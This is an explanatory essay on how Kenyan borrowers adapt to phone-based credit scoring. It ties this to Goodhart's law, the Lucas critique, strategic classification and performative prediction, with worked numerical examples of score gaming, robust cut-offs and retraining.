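# How borrowers adapt to algorithmic credit scores, and what this shows about optimization targets

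## How phone-based lending turns behaviour into a credit limit

Digital credit is lending by phone. A person applies for a small, short-term loan through an app or a simple menu on the handset, and a computer program approves or refuses the request within minutes, usually without any employee of the lender looking at it. If the loan is approved, the money goes to the person's mobile-money account, an electronic wallet that works without a bank account. The dominant mobile-money service in Kenya is M-Pesa, which the phone operator Safaricom runs. Many borrowers have no payslip, collateral or history with a bank, so lenders judge them on how they use the phone, how money moves through the wallet and whether they repaid the last loan. Lenders use this information to calculate a credit score, a number meant to predict repayment, and the score determines the person's limit, the most they may borrow.

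Borrowers who want a higher limit have good reason to find out what raises it. Once they act on what they learn, the records the lender scores are partly a response to the scoring, and a habit that used to predict repayment may no longer predict it. The same problem arises whenever someone chooses a measurable quantity as an optimization target, the thing to increase, in place of something harder to measure. Kenya is a good place to study this because phone lending began there early and reached a large part of the population. *Strengthening Resilience and Financial Health through Digital Credit*, Carboni's report for the mobile operators' association GSMA, cites World Bank data showing that a third of Kenyan adults borrowed from a mobile-money provider in 2024.

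### One loan, start to finish

Suppose a vegetable seller in Nairobi has used M-Pesa for a year and asks for a first loan. The lender starts by collecting data, which Carboni says usually consists of phone records, airtime purchases and mobile-money transactions. Lenders often want at least six months of history. The lender then uses these records to compute features, which are measured facts such as the number of calls the seller made in a week or the average wallet balance.

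To calculate the seller's score, the lender starts with the features of earlier borrowers and a record of which of them repaid. A statistical model finds the combination of features that best separated those who repaid from those who didn't, and the lender applies the resulting formula to the seller's features. A feature can affect the score because it correlated with repayment in the old records, even if it does not cause repayment or have any obvious connection with it. The lender uses human judgement when designing the system and hardly at all afterwards. "No credit officer read 8.37 million applications," Kevin Mutiso, who chairs an association of Kenyan digital lenders, wrote in allAfrica's *Ai Already Decides Who Gets a Loan in Kenya* (2026).

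The first loan is typically tiny, perhaps a few hundred or a few thousand shillings (KSh500 is about four US dollars), and runs for 7 to 30 days. A small loan lets the lender learn about a new borrower while risking little money. This matters because, according to Carboni, providers commonly plan for 30 to 40 percent of loans to default. If the borrower repays, the lender raises the limit, and raises it again after the next repayment. Under this practice, the limit ladder, each repayment returns the lender's money and also becomes an input to the next score.

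*Report on the Competition Authority of Kenya Digital Credit Market Inquiry* (Putman, Mazer and Blackmon, 2021) provides the most detailed public analysis of how Kenyan loan terms change with a borrower's record, using account-level data from several lenders. At one lender, each extra shilling of accumulated late penalties was associated with a loan 1.16 shillings smaller, after controlling for the number of loans the person had taken and the total amount borrowed. Borrowers who had never incurred a penalty nevertheless paid more than the average price after their seventh loan. The lender had raised its rates partway through the period, which explains some of this, but the increase for these borrowers remained after the researchers accounted for that change. These are correlations at a single lender, but they suggest that a good record there allowed people to borrow more without making their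 loans cheaper.

Borrowing on those terms is expensive. Putman and colleagues calculated an annualized cost from the number of days each borrower kept the money, and found a median of 96.5 percent and a mean of 280.5 percent. The mean is higher partly because some borrowers repaid early, and so paid a month's charge for money they kept for a week.

If the seller fails to repay, the lender may add a late fee, then cut or freeze the limit. It may also report the debt to a credit reference bureau, which pools repayment records across lenders, so an unpaid loan in one app can hold down the limit in another. Mutiso recalls that the bureaus blacklisted millions of Kenyans over mobile loans, many of them below KSh500, before mass delistings followed. Mwanaspoti's *Cash-thirsty Kenyans tap 5.5m loans from digital lenders* relays complaints from the Competition Authority about lenders harassing the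 people in a borrower's phone contacts, and describes one company whose apps bombarded people with calls and texts urging them to press their contacts to pay. Repaying on time therefore protects the seller's future limit, reputation with other lenders and sometimes reputation with friends, whether or not the loan was a good idea.

### Three kinds of lender and what each can observe

The oldest Kenyan products are bank loans that customers reach through the M-Pesa menu. The Commercial Bank of Africa, now NCBA, launched M-Shwari with Safaricom in 2012, and the bank KCB offers a similar product called KCB M-Pesa. M-Shwari combines a savings account with a loan, so the bank can observe savings as well as phone use. People Daily's *Why your Fuliza limit is not growing, Safaricom explains* reproduces the company's reply to a frustrated customer, which lists the inputs as savings and average use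 of Safaricom's data, voice and M-Pesa services, and says the bank then sets a limit at its discretion. The newspaper therefore advised readers to use Safaricom more, repay on time and keep a clean record at the credit bureau. Safaricom earns money from the calls, data and transfers that count towards the limit, so it benefits when customers buy more of them in the hope of a bigger loan, whether or not the purchases help predict repayment.

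Fuliza, which dates from January 2019, is an overdraft. When an M-Pesa user tries to pay for something with too little in the wallet, Fuliza covers the gap up to the user's limit. According to Carboni, users must have held an active account for at least six months, and they pay a one-time access fee of 1 percent, then a varying daily charge after three free days. KCB and NCBA provide the credit and base limits on the customer's transaction history with Safaricom, which says this includes whether the customer repaid its airtime advances. The system automatically takes what the user owes from the next money to arrive in the wallet, so a Fuliza repayment record mainly shows that money kept coming in. It shows much less about whether the borrower planned for the debt or could spare the cash that day.

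Apps such as Tala and Branch are not part of this arrangement. They do not own the wallet, and they have relied on data the phone's owner lets them read instead of the operator's internal records. In the industry's early years this could include text messages (among them M-Pesa receipts), call logs, contacts and device details, though Google has since restricted what loan apps on its store may collect. The apps also use their own records of the customer's past loans and whatever the credit bureau holds. All three kinds of lender have almost no data on a person who earns and spends in cash.

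Among the users Putman and colleagues surveyed who had taken a digital loan, 91 percent had used one of the bank products (M-Shwari, Fuliza or KCB M-Pesa), and only 38 percent had ever used anything else. The true share for lending apps was probably even lower, because the respondents were better off than average and so more likely to own a phone that runs them. Fuliza alone now has 9.1 million active users, according to Carboni.

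### The size of the market

Official totals cover a different part of this lending. The Central Bank of Kenya licenses "digital credit providers", which Kenyans.co.ke's *CBK Approves 41 New Digital Credit Providers, Brings Total Number to 126* describes as institutions that lend through digital platforms and take no deposits. The totals therefore exclude lending by banks, including M-Shwari and Fuliza. The Central Bank of Kenya's *Licensing of Digital Credit Providers* (2026) counted 252 licensed firms in July 2026. Capital FM's *CBK licenses 29 more digital lenders, taking total to 281* (2026) reported that another 29 licences had brought the number to 281 by October.

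Borrowers owed these firms KSh153.8 billion, about US$1.18 billion, in June 2026, according to The Rio Times' *Kenya Digital Loan Book Doubles in a Year* (2026), which attributes the figure to the central bank. That is consistent with the bank's own releases, which give KSh150.56 billion for May and KSh165.1 billion, spread over 9.6 million loans, for August. These totals almost certainly cover only loans still on the books, although the releases describe them as loans "granted", which could also mean all loans made since licensing began. Business Today quotes KSh109.8 billion "granted" as of November 2025, close to the KSh110.1 billion listed as outstanding one month later in the central bank's annual report.

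The total doubled from KSh76.8 billion in June 2025 (Odeny, 2025, *CBK licenses 27 more Digital Credit Providers, raising total to 153*) to the June 2026 figure, but borrowing itself may have grown by less. The number of licensed firms also roughly doubled over the period, and a lender that was already operating adds its whole loan book to the official count when it gets a licence. The central bank attributes the growth in 2025 mainly to the increase in licensed providers.

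The loans are small. Business Daily reports that they averaged KSh16,341 (about US$125) in December 2025, up 17.4 percent in a year, and that people increasingly borrow for food and school fees. Capital FM's *CBK* (2026) says the average was broadly unchanged over the same year, but it also reports that the value of loans rose by 99.6 percent and the number of accounts by only 71 percent, so the average must have risen. Most loans are smaller than the average, or at least below KSh20,000, according to Sacco Review's *Digital lenders overtake microfinance banks with ksh 76.8bn in June 2025*.

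Banks also lend by phone. Amadala (2026) reports that KCB alone pays out KSh1.5 billion in mobile loans every day. If those loans lasted a month on average, KCB would have about KSh45 billion outstanding at any moment.

### From welfare to features: a chain of stand-ins

A government or charity that promotes digital credit wants borrowers to be better off. A lender wants sound loans, which are repaid and earn more than they cost. Nobody can observe either outcome while the vegetable seller waits for an answer, so the lender needs a proxy, a measurable quantity used in place of the goal. Sound lending stands in for the borrower's welfare, on the assumption that people repay loans that did them good. Repayment by the due date stands in for sound lending. Because repayment also lies in the future, the lender uses a score in its place, and bases the score on features that stand in for the seller's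 habits and means.

A loan can be sound for the lender and still harm the borrower, as when a family skips meals to pay on time. Punctual repayment is also an imperfect sign of sound lending. Putman and colleagues found borrowers who habitually paid late, with penalties, but eventually repaid in full, and such customers may well earn a lender more than punctual ones do. The researchers also found people who took out one mobile loan to pay off another. The first lender then records a success, although the borrower now owes the money to another lender.

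A score can fail to predict repayment even when no one tries to influence it. After Kenya's shutdown in March 2020, a lender using a model fitted to 2019 records was scoring borrowers in a different economy. The share of surveyed borrowers with several mobile loans open at once rose from 33 to 44 percent. A feature may also have meant different things for different borrowers from the start. Carboni points out that scoring can exclude women and rural people who move less money through their phones, even if they would repay reliably.

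When a score stops predicting repayment, the lender can look for better features or refit the model, and it has a financial motive to do so. But a more accurate score does not help if repayment no longer indicates whether borrowers are better off. It may even harm borrowers, because it makes the lender better at finding people who will repay however much hardship it causes them.

### Gaming, improvement and fraud

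Borrowers can respond to scoring through improvement, gaming or fraud. Improvement means changing both a feature the score uses and the underlying quality, such as the ability to repay. Gaming means changing only the feature. Fraud means making the record false, for instance about who is borrowing. Each category has borderline cases.

Suppose the seller starts putting KSh200 a week into M-Shwari because savings raise the limit. The money would still cover a repayment in a bad week, so this is improvement for as long as the savings stay there. If the seller withdraws everything on the day the limit rises, the deposits were gaming, but the lender could not have known that when they were made.

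Suppose the seller sends KSh1,000 to a cousin, who sends it back, and they repeat this every evening. This is almost pure gaming, since turnover in the wallet rises but neither of them is richer. The lender's records are accurate, because every transfer took place, but the inference from a busy wallet to a thriving business is wrong. Two traders who lend each other money for stock would produce much the same records for honest reasons.

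When a thief borrows with a stolen identity card, the lender scores one person and lends to another, which is plainly fraud. But families share phones, and a son may borrow on a SIM card in his mother's name with her full agreement. Her data is genuine and nobody has manipulated it, and he may repay on time, but the score still describes the wrong person. Stricter identity checks would stop both the thief and the son, but would not stop the cousins from sending money to each other.

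### Goodhart's law and the Lucas critique

Two economists described the general problem in the 1970s, both writing about governments. Charles Goodhart, then an adviser at the Bank of England, wrote in a 1975 paper on British monetary policy that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once the authorities try to use it for control. The Bank had found what looked like a stable relation between the quantity of money, incomes and interest rates, but it broke down in the early 1970s, just as the Bank began to rely on it. The better-known wording, that a measure which becomes a target stops being a good measure, comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern in 1997.

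Robert Lucas gave a reason in *Econometric Policy Evaluation: A Critique* (1976). Economists of the time used equations estimated from past data to forecast what a new policy would do. Lucas objected that the equations summarized choices people had made under the old policy, based on what they expected then. When the policy changes, people choose differently, so the old equations no longer apply. His best-known example was the relation between inflation and unemployment. If inflation lowers unemployment only when it surprises people, the effect disappears when a government inflates on purpose year after year and people come to expect it.

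The same objection applies to credit models. Suppose a lender finds in its old records that people who save a little every week repay more often. Those people saved for their own reasons. Once borrowers learn that saving raises limits, others start saving to raise their own, and the lender is applying a relationship it estimated from people with different motives. Refitting the model on newer records helps only until borrowers respond to the new version. Lucas proposed modelling the decision behind the behaviour, so that the forecast includes people's response to the rule.

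Neither idea can be used to predict how large the damage will be. Goodhart described a tendency, and some features remain good predictors of repayment even when borrowers try to raise their scores, because they are hard to change without becoming a better borrower. How much predictive power a feature loses depends on how hard it is for people to change and how much they value a higher limit.

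## Models of applicants who know the scoring rule

Strategic classification combines those two quantities, the difficulty of changing a feature and the value of a higher limit, in a game with two moves. The lender first publishes a scoring rule and commits to it. Applicants then work out which changes to their features are worth the effort, and make them. The lender therefore has to choose a rule for its accuracy after applicants respond, not its accuracy on old records. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) set out the version of this game that much later work builds on, in which a Jury publishes the rule and a Contestant, who knows the rule, adapts.

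### Two borrowers with different costs

Suppose a lender scores applicants on one feature, their average mobile wallet balance, in hundreds of shillings. Each applicant has a natural level η, the balance they would keep if nobody scored it, and a manipulation cost c. Holding the balance d units above the natural level costs the applicant (c/2)d², so each additional shilling is harder to find than the last. The score is βx plus a constant, the intercept, where x is the observed balance and β is its weight. Each extra unit gains the applicant β points and costs cd, so the applicant stops at d = β/c.

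If raising a balance takes every applicant the same effort, this does not harm the lender. With β = 1 and c = 1, every balance rises by exactly one unit, so the lender lowers the intercept by one and recovers every natural level. But each applicant has put in half a point's worth of effort to stay in the same place, and anyone who stopped would look like a worse borrower than they are.

When applicants have different costs, the score can rank them in the wrong order. Applicant A has a natural level of 10 and a cost of 1, and shows a balance of 11. Applicant B has a natural level of 10.5 but a cost of 4, perhaps because B has no relative who can lend money for a few days, and shows 10.75. B is the better borrower, but A gets the higher score. Changing the intercept cannot fix this, because the lender would have to subtract 1 from A's balance and 0.25 from B's, and it cannot see who has which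 cost.

To measure the damage across a whole population, assume that quality equals the natural level, that natural levels have a variance of 1, and that half the applicants have each cost regardless of their quality. The intercept can remove the average shift but not the variation around it. Applicants raise the feature by β/c, and 1/c is either 1 or 0.25, which gives it a variance of 0.1406. The average squared gap between score and quality is then

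(1 − β)² + 0.1406β⁴.

The first term is the error from giving too little weight to real differences in balance. The second is the error from gaming, which grows with the fourth power of β because a higher weight makes people move the feature further and also multiplies that movement in the lender's score.

| Weight β | How the lender arrives at it | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Ignores the balance and gives everyone the average score | 1.000 |
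| 0.84 | Commits to the weight that works best after people respond | 0.096 |
| 0.90 | Refits the weight until new data no longer call for a change | 0.102 |
| 1 | Uses the relationship in records from before people responded | 0.141 |

Even with a naive weight of 1 on the balance, the lender's error is 86 percent lower than without it. Proxy collapse is only partial in this example, and a lender that dropped the balance because people game it would do far worse than one that kept using it at the naive weight.

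Gaming does much more damage when the stakes are higher. If a higher score became worth twice as much to every applicant, each would move the feature twice as far and the gaming term would quadruple. The best weight would fall to two-thirds, and the error at that weight would rise from 0.096 to 0.222. On a limit ladder, where each repayment lets a borrower take a larger loan, a feature that was safe to use for a KSh500 loan might not be safe for a much larger one.

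### Why the lender should use less of what it knows

The best weight in the table, 0.84, is lower than the weight the lender's data would support. When applicants respond to 0.84, their balances contain less gaming, and regressing quality on those balances gives a coefficient of about 0.91. Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, proved that in the linear model, a designer who can commit to a scoring rule should generally put less weight on a manipulable feature than the data seem to justify. In their numerical example, where gaming ability varies more, refitting settles at a weight of 0.68, while the optimal weight is 0.59.

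Their argument starts from the refitted rule, whose weight of 0.90 is the best one for the data the lender receives. Reducing the weight slightly does little harm, because small changes near an optimum have little effect. But even a slight reduction makes people game less, which improves the data. The gain is larger than the loss until the weight reaches 0.84.

A lender will struggle to keep to the lower weight. Once applicants have responded to a weight of 0.84, the lender could cut its error from 0.096 to 0.089 by switching to 0.91, and applicants who expect the switch will game the score as if it had already happened. Competition makes the lower weight even harder to keep, because a lender that deliberately underuses its data loses good customers to rivals that do not. Frankel and Kartik therefore treat the refitted weight as a prediction of what a competitive market will produce. By that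 reasoning, any one of Kenya's 281 licensed digital lenders has little room to underweight data. The banks that lend through the M-Pesa menu, which nearly all digital borrowers have used, have more room.

The value of commitment depends on which borrowers game the score. In the two-cost example, commitment improves on refitting by only 0.006, and most of the available gain comes from recognising that behaviour has changed. When gaming ability is unrelated to quality, the optimal weight is never more than about a fifth below the refitted one. The gain from commitment can be much larger when weak borrowers are the most willing or able to game. Desperate applicants with poor prospects might fit this pattern. In an extreme case constructed by Frankel and Kartik, the refitted rule does barely better than giving everyone the same score, while the committed rule is almost perfectly accurate. If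 well-off borrowers game most easily, gaming does less harm because it tends to raise the scores of people who deserve high scores anyway.

The result also depends on what the lender wants. Frankel and Kartik treat all manipulation as waste and judge a rule only by its accuracy. They acknowledge that a designer who values the behaviour itself, such as a bank that earns money on deposits, may prefer a higher weight.

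*Scoring Strategic Agents* (Ball, 2019) extends the analysis to scores that combine many features, as real ones do. In its model, an intermediary observes the features and passes only a score to the lender, much as a credit bureau does. The best score underweights some features to discourage gaming and overweights others so that it stays correct on average. Relative to what the data would support, it most underweights the features that borrowers differ most in their ability to game. It also heavily underweights those that would be most accurate without gaming, because lenders are tempted to rely on them.

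Ball's intermediary solves part of the commitment problem by showing the lender only the total score. If the lender saw every feature, it would undo the underweighting. Because it cannot tell which feature produced the total, it can do no better than accept the score as it stands. Withholding data from the lender therefore makes its decisions more accurate. This requires at least two features, since a linear score built on one feature reveals that feature completely. A lender that can commit to its own decisions does better still. Ball assumes throughout that gaming ability is unrelated to quality, so his results do not cover desperate borrowers.

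### Cut-offs and robust rules

A lender first decides whether to approve a new applicant, and using a cut-off for this decision changes how people respond. They have no reason to improve a score that already passes, or to raise one that cannot reach the cut-off. Suppose approval is worth 2 points to each applicant, everyone has a manipulation cost of 1, and the lender wants to lend to people with natural levels of 10 or more. Raising the balance by 2 units costs 2 points, so nobody will raise it further. If the lender sets the cut-off at 10, everyone with a natural level of 8 or more gets a loan. If it sets the cut-off at 12, people with natural levels from 10 up to 12 raise their balances to 12, and people below 10 leave theirs unchanged. The lender then makes no mistakes, although many of the balances it sees are inflated.

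A strategy-robust rule is one the lender designs in advance to account for how applicants will respond to it. Hardt and colleagues showed how to learn such rules from examples when costs are separable, meaning that the cost of moving from one set of features to another depends on a price attached to each. In their example, a school admits children based on the number of books in their home, and going from 50 books to 100 costs the price of 50 books. For separable costs, their algorithm runs efficiently and can get arbitrarily close to the lowest error any rule can achieve when applicants respond strategically.

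For costs in general, they proved that even approximating the best rule is NP-hard, so no efficient method exists unless a very large class of apparently difficult problems turns out to be easy. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) strengthens this result by proving that an algorithm cannot efficiently find even a locally optimal rule, one that no small change would improve, unless a class of apparently difficult local search problems also turns out to be easy. These theorems concern the worst case. They rule out an efficient method that works for every pattern of costs, but a lender with one cut-off on one score does not have to solve that general problem.

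A more practical worry is that the lender must know applicants' costs of gaming the score. Hardt and colleagues tested their method on spam reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network. They based their cost function roughly on the revenue a spammer would lose by altering a message, for instance by removing a link to malware. The robust classifier beat a standard one even when the assumed costs were substantially wrong and there was only a little gaming. However, the researchers simulated the gaming, and a spammer's costs are probably easier to guess than a household's.

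### Who pays for robustness

The cut-off of 12 is accurate because it makes good borrowers spend effort. Someone with a natural level of 10 deserves a loan under the lender's own standard but must spend 2 points of effort to get it, which is all the loan is worth. In *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, Milli, Miller and colleagues (2019) call the average effort that people who would repay must spend to win approval the social burden. They proved that this burden always rises when a lender gains accuracy by raising its cut-off above the level it would use if nobody responded. The most accurate cut-off is therefore also the most burdensome one worth considering. A lender, or a regulator acting for borrowers, could choose a cut-off between that one and the level for applicants who don't respond.

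Milli and colleagues illustrated the argument with 301,536 US credit scores, rescaled from 0 to 100, and records of whether each person had gone at least 90 days without paying a debt. Among people who repaid, Black borrowers tended to have lower scores than white borrowers, so raising the cut-off increased the burden on creditworthy Black borrowers by more. For example, two people who would both repay might score 55 and 45. At a cut-off of 50, the first needs no extra points and the second needs 5. At 58, a typical cut-off for the best US loan rates, they need 3 and 13, so the gap between them has doubled. If each point is also twice as hard for the second person to gain, the gap in burden widens even faster.

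Milli and colleagues used real scores and repayment records in that study, but they assumed the cost of changing a score, trying several values for a fixed price per point. They did not observe anyone changing a score. The case study establishes that the groups differ in the way the theorem requires, but it does not estimate how much money robust scoring costs anyone.

*The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation* (Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan, 2019) studied unequal costs. According to Milli and colleagues' summary, the lender's best rule wrongly rejects people only in the high-cost group and wrongly accepts people only in the low-cost group. The two-cost example shows the same pattern. With approval still worth 2 points, applicants with a cost of 1 can raise their balance by 2 units and those with a cost of 4 by only 1, so no single cut-off classifies both groups correctly. At a cut-off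 of 11.5, low-cost applicants get loans if their natural level is at least 9.5, so some weak borrowers are accepted. High-cost applicants need a natural level of at least 10.5, so some good borrowers are rejected.

Hu and colleagues also found that subsidizing the disadvantaged group's costs can leave both groups of applicants worse off. Suppose a subsidy lets high-cost applicants raise their balance by 1.5 units instead of 1, and the lender responds by raising the cut-off to 12. High-cost applicants who start at 10.5 or above still get loans, but most now spend more to get them, even with the subsidy. Low-cost applicants must raise their balances further, and those between 9.5 and 10 lose their loans. Only the lender clearly gains. A policy that helps poorer borrowers meet a score's requirements could fail in this way if the lender is free to change them.

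### When a score can make people better borrowers

The models discussed so far treat applicants' effort as waste, but a rule that nobody could influence would prevent improvement as well as gaming. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, asked when a rule can direct effort into the activity the evaluator wants.

Their main example is a student who can study, cheat on a test or copy homework. An hour of study adds 2 points to the test and 2 to the homework. An hour of cheating adds 3 points to the test alone, and an hour of copying adds 3 to the homework alone. If the grade depends only on the test, cheating raises it more than studying does. If the teacher counts both equally, an hour of study raises the average by 2 points and an hour of cheating or copying raises it by 1.5, so a student who cares only about the grade studies.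 The combined grade rewards study because study raises both scores, even though each score is easier to raise by cheating or copying.

Now suppose cheating and copying each add 5 points an hour. The student can get the same marks as from an hour of study with 24 minutes of each, leaving 12 minutes to spare. No choice of weights, or more elaborate rule that rewards higher marks, can then make study the best option. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that some linear rule will induce the desired effort unless people can get the same features from a mixture of other activities that takes less effort, in which case no rule that rewards higher features will.

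This complicates the advice that lenders should underweight whatever people can game. Running a market stall better might raise wallet turnover, savings and punctual repayment, while sending money back and forth to a cousin raises only turnover. A lender that drops savings from the score because some people fake them may also remove the incentive to run the stall better. The weights that predict best may therefore differ from those that encourage the best behaviour.

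Kleinberg and Raghavan assume that the evaluator already knows which activities are worth encouraging and how each one affects the features. Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, examined what that knowledge involves. A company might hire programmers partly on their contributions to open-source software. Contributing may make people more skilled, or skilled people may like to contribute, and past data could look identical in both cases. Unless contributing causes skill, rewarding it produces more contributions but not better programmers. Similarly, rewarding weekly saving improves loan repayment only if saving makes people more likely to repay.

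Miller and colleagues define the improvement a rule induces as average quality after people respond, minus average quality before. They prove that finding a rule with positive improvement is at least as hard as discovering the direction of cause and effect. They start by assuming a procedure that takes any data and any set of costs for changing each variable, and either returns a rule that induces improvement or reports that none exists. This procedure could be used to find the direction of cause and effect between two variables known to be directly connected, such as saving and repayment. Repayment would be the quality to improve, and the costs would be set so that people can change only saving. Saving affects repayment if the procedure finds a rule that works; otherwise, repayment affects saving. Repeating this for every connected pair would reveal the whole causal structure, which is generally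 impossible from past records alone. The theorem assumes that changing a cause can always improve its effect, which is true in a broad class of models but not in all.

A lender therefore can't learn whether rewarding a habit creates better borrowers just by collecting more loan records. The lender needs outside knowledge or an experiment, such as encouraging a random group to save and then comparing its repayment with that of other borrowers. Miller and colleagues add that their theorem does not make good incentives impossible, since people do discover causes.

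A lender also can't avoid the problem by using only features that cause repayment. In one of their examples, a rule scores people only on a consequence of quality and still induces improvement, because changing the cause and the consequence together is easier than faking the consequence. A healthy balance at the end of the month might work this way if a business finds it easier to trade well than to borrow the money for a day. Whether a feature invites gaming depends on both the causal structure and how hard it is to improve or fake the feature.

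Their definition judges a rule by its average effect, which can hide differences between borrowers. A rule could count as inducing improvement if it led a tenth of borrowers to become much more reliable and everyone else just to move money around. *Causal Strategic Classification* (2023) also separates feature changes that alter a person's true outcome from those that don't, and it does so when fitting the rule. Earlier models usually held the outcome fixed while the features changed. A lender that ignored the difference could penalize people for savings that had made them safer borrowers.

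### The case for secrecy

Lenders could instead keep the scoring rule secret. Applicants who don't know that their wallet balance counts have no reason to inflate it. In the linear model, the score becomes perfectly accurate again if applicants know nothing about the rule.

A score can be less accurate when only some applicants know the rule than when all or none do. Suppose every applicant has the same cost of 1, the weight stays at 1, and a share p of applicants learn that the balance counts. Those applicants each add one unit, and the rest add nothing. The squared error is p(1 − p), which is zero when nobody or everybody knows and peaks at 0.25 when half do. That peak is higher than the 0.141 that unequal costs produced earlier. When the rule leaks to only some applicants, they respond unequally, which the intercept cannot correct, and the informed applicants outscore equally good borrowers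 who don't know the rule.

Hardt and colleagues doubted that a scoring rule would stay secret, since people can learn about it by seeing who gets accepted, but they allowed that some cases might require secrecy. Kleinberg and Raghavan add that secrecy favours insiders. Kenyan borrowers know part of the rule, because Safaricom has listed the kinds of behaviour that affect an M-Shwari limit but not how much each one counts.

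People may also learn different things about a scoring rule depending on whom they know, and this can affect which weights serve them best. *Information Discrepancy in Strategic Learning* (2021) models groups that infer the rule from what they can observe. One group might understand the effects of features 1 and 3, and another the effects of features 2 and 3. A designer who wants to raise the welfare of both groups then has reason to put extra weight on feature 3, which both understand.

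By keeping the weight secret, the lender also loses the benefit of committing to a lower one, because commitment works only if applicants believe it. Suppose the lender in the two-cost example quietly reduces the weight while applicants still act as if it were 1. The lowest error it can reach is then 0.123, compared with 0.096 when it announces the change and applicants believe it. Applicants also keep working to inflate a feature that counts for less than they think.

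*Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme et al., 2021) makes the general argument. It defines the "price of opacity" as the extra prediction error a lender incurs by hiding a robust rule instead of publishing it, and gives conditions under which hiding the rule increases error. For example, the cut-off of 12 works because people with natural levels between 10 and 12 know they must raise their level to 12. If the lender hides the cut-off, a good borrower may guess 11, stop there and be refused. A lender that relies on secrecy would do better with a rule designed for people who don't respond, but that rule fails as soon as applicants learn it.

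Whether to hide the scoring rule from applicants depends on how well the lender can keep it secret and on what applicants would do if they knew it. Hiding the role of a feature that is easy to fake and has no effect on repayment does borrowers little harm, but if the behaviour it rewards would make someone a better borrower, secrecy prevents that improvement too. Ball's proposal instead hides the separate features from the lender, while applicants know exactly how the score works.

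### Applicants who guess, miss and copy

The standard model assumes that applicants know the rule exactly and calculate the best response. With a cut-off at 12, it implausibly predicts that everyone with a natural level between 10 and 12 ends up at exactly 12, so the lender should see many applicants at 12 and none between 10 and 12. Jagadeesan, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt, in *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification* (2021), objected that perfectly informed, rational applicants produce such abrupt jumps, which real data often lack. They proposed a model of noisy responses, in which people aim for the cut-off and sometimes miss.

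The earlier results depend to different degrees on applicants calculating perfectly. Frankel and Kartik's result requires only that people change a feature in proportion to its weight, and they note that one can simply assume people behave this way. Miller and colleagues' theorem holds for people who respond only approximately well. The social burden measures the money or effort good borrowers would need to get approved, whether or not they calculate it. The robust cut-off depends most on perfect calculation, because its accuracy requires people to change their features exactly as much as the lender expects. Milli and colleagues suggest that a lender whose applicants are still learning could start at the ordinary cut-off and raise it gradually. Their example of such learning is romance authors who used private chat groups to share ways of gaming Amazon's book recommendations.

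*Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) relaxes the assumptions further. Its applicants may misunderstand both the rule and the way one habit affects another, and they put in enough effort to pass with reasonably high probability instead of maximizing their score. That seems closer to how someone who needs KSh2,000 by Friday would behave. The paper also separates two kinds of ignorance that lenders could address differently. Publishing the weights helps a borrower who doesn't know that savings count, but not one who knows this and doesn't know how to save more.

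People who cannot see a scoring rule may copy someone the lender accepted. *Beyond Independent Manipulation* (Lv, Mao and colleagues, 2026) models applicants who change their features to resemble accepted people similar to themselves. The paper derives this behaviour from a fairness requirement that similar people receive similar decisions, which makes imitation a reasonable strategy. In the standard model, a person's response depends only on their own features and the rule, but with imitation it also depends on which accepted people they can see. A borrower may therefore copy habits that have no effect on their score, and two people who would find the same changes equally difficult may respond differently because they have different friends.

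Lv and colleagues train their classifier on simulated imitation, randomly varying which accepted peers each applicant can see. They report that it treats similar people more consistently after manipulation, with competitive accuracy, on synthetic and real datasets. In these tests, the researchers' program altered people's features according to the model, so no actual imitation was observed. The results are evidence that a lender could prepare for imitation if it occurs in this form, but they do not show how often borrowers copy one another or how accurately.

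## Models of lenders who retrain on data their own scores have shaped

A strategy-robust rule requires the lender to know in advance how applicants will respond. According to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025), the usual practice is instead to keep the model secret and retrain it on data gathered while the previous version was in use. Retraining doesn't require a theory of how applicants behave, but the new data come from people who responded to the old model, passed its cut-off and borrowed at the prices it set, so each model affects the data used to train the next.

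Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues gave this process a general mathematical form in *Performative Prediction* (2020). Their framework includes strategic classification as a special case, but it also covers changes that don't involve gaming. For instance, a lender's forecast might affect the loan terms, which might then affect whether the borrower repays.

### Stable models and optimal models

Let θ stand for everything that defines the lender's model, such as its weights and intercept. Let D(θ) be the distribution of features and repayment outcomes that the lender would see after putting θ into use. The performative risk of a model is its average error on the data it produces:

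PR(θ) = the average of ℓ(z; θ) over records z in D(θ),

where ℓ(z; θ) is the error, or loss, of model θ on record z. Changing θ therefore affects the risk in two ways, by changing the predictions and by changing the records.

A performatively optimal model has the lowest performative risk. A model is performatively stable if no other model has a lower average loss on the data it produces, so a lender that refits it on the latest records gets the same model back. Another model might still have lower performative risk because it would produce different data, but the lender has no records from that model and so no sign that it should switch.

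In the two-cost example, where half the applicants can raise their wallet balance four times as easily as the rest, the performative risk of a weight β on the balance is (1 − β)² + 0.1406β⁴. The committed weight of 0.84 minimizes this risk. The refitted weight of 0.90 is stable, meaning that retraining on the data it produces returns the same weight.

### When retraining settles

Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining converges to a single stable model if

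ε < γ/L.

The sensitivity ε limits how far the data can move when the model changes by one unit. For a lender, ε is small if features are hard to change or a higher credit limit is worth little to borrowers, and large if borrowers can easily change a feature that qualifies them for a big loan.

The strong convexity γ measures how sharply the average loss rises as the parameters move away from their best values. It is low when different models fit the data almost equally well. For instance, if airtime purchases and calls rise and fall together, the lender can shift weight from one to the other with little effect on accuracy, so a small change in the records can produce a very different model. A penalty on large weights increases γ.

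The smoothness L limits how much a change in a record can alter the direction in which that record moves the parameters. When L is high, modest changes in borrowers' records can change the next model substantially.

The proof follows one round of retraining. If the lender changes its model by a distance Δ, the data move by at most εΔ. This changes the gradient of the expected loss by at most LεΔ, and the best-fitting model then moves by at most (Lε/γ)Δ. When Lε/γ is below 1, each adjustment is smaller than the last. If the ratio is one half, ten rounds shrink the adjustments to less than a thousandth of their original size.

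The condition is sufficient, and it is also necessary in a worst-case sense, because above the threshold retraining fails on some problems, though it may still work on others. In their review, *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (2023), Hardt and Mendler-Dünner stress that ordinary convexity, where the loss has no false minima but may be flat near the bottom, is not enough.

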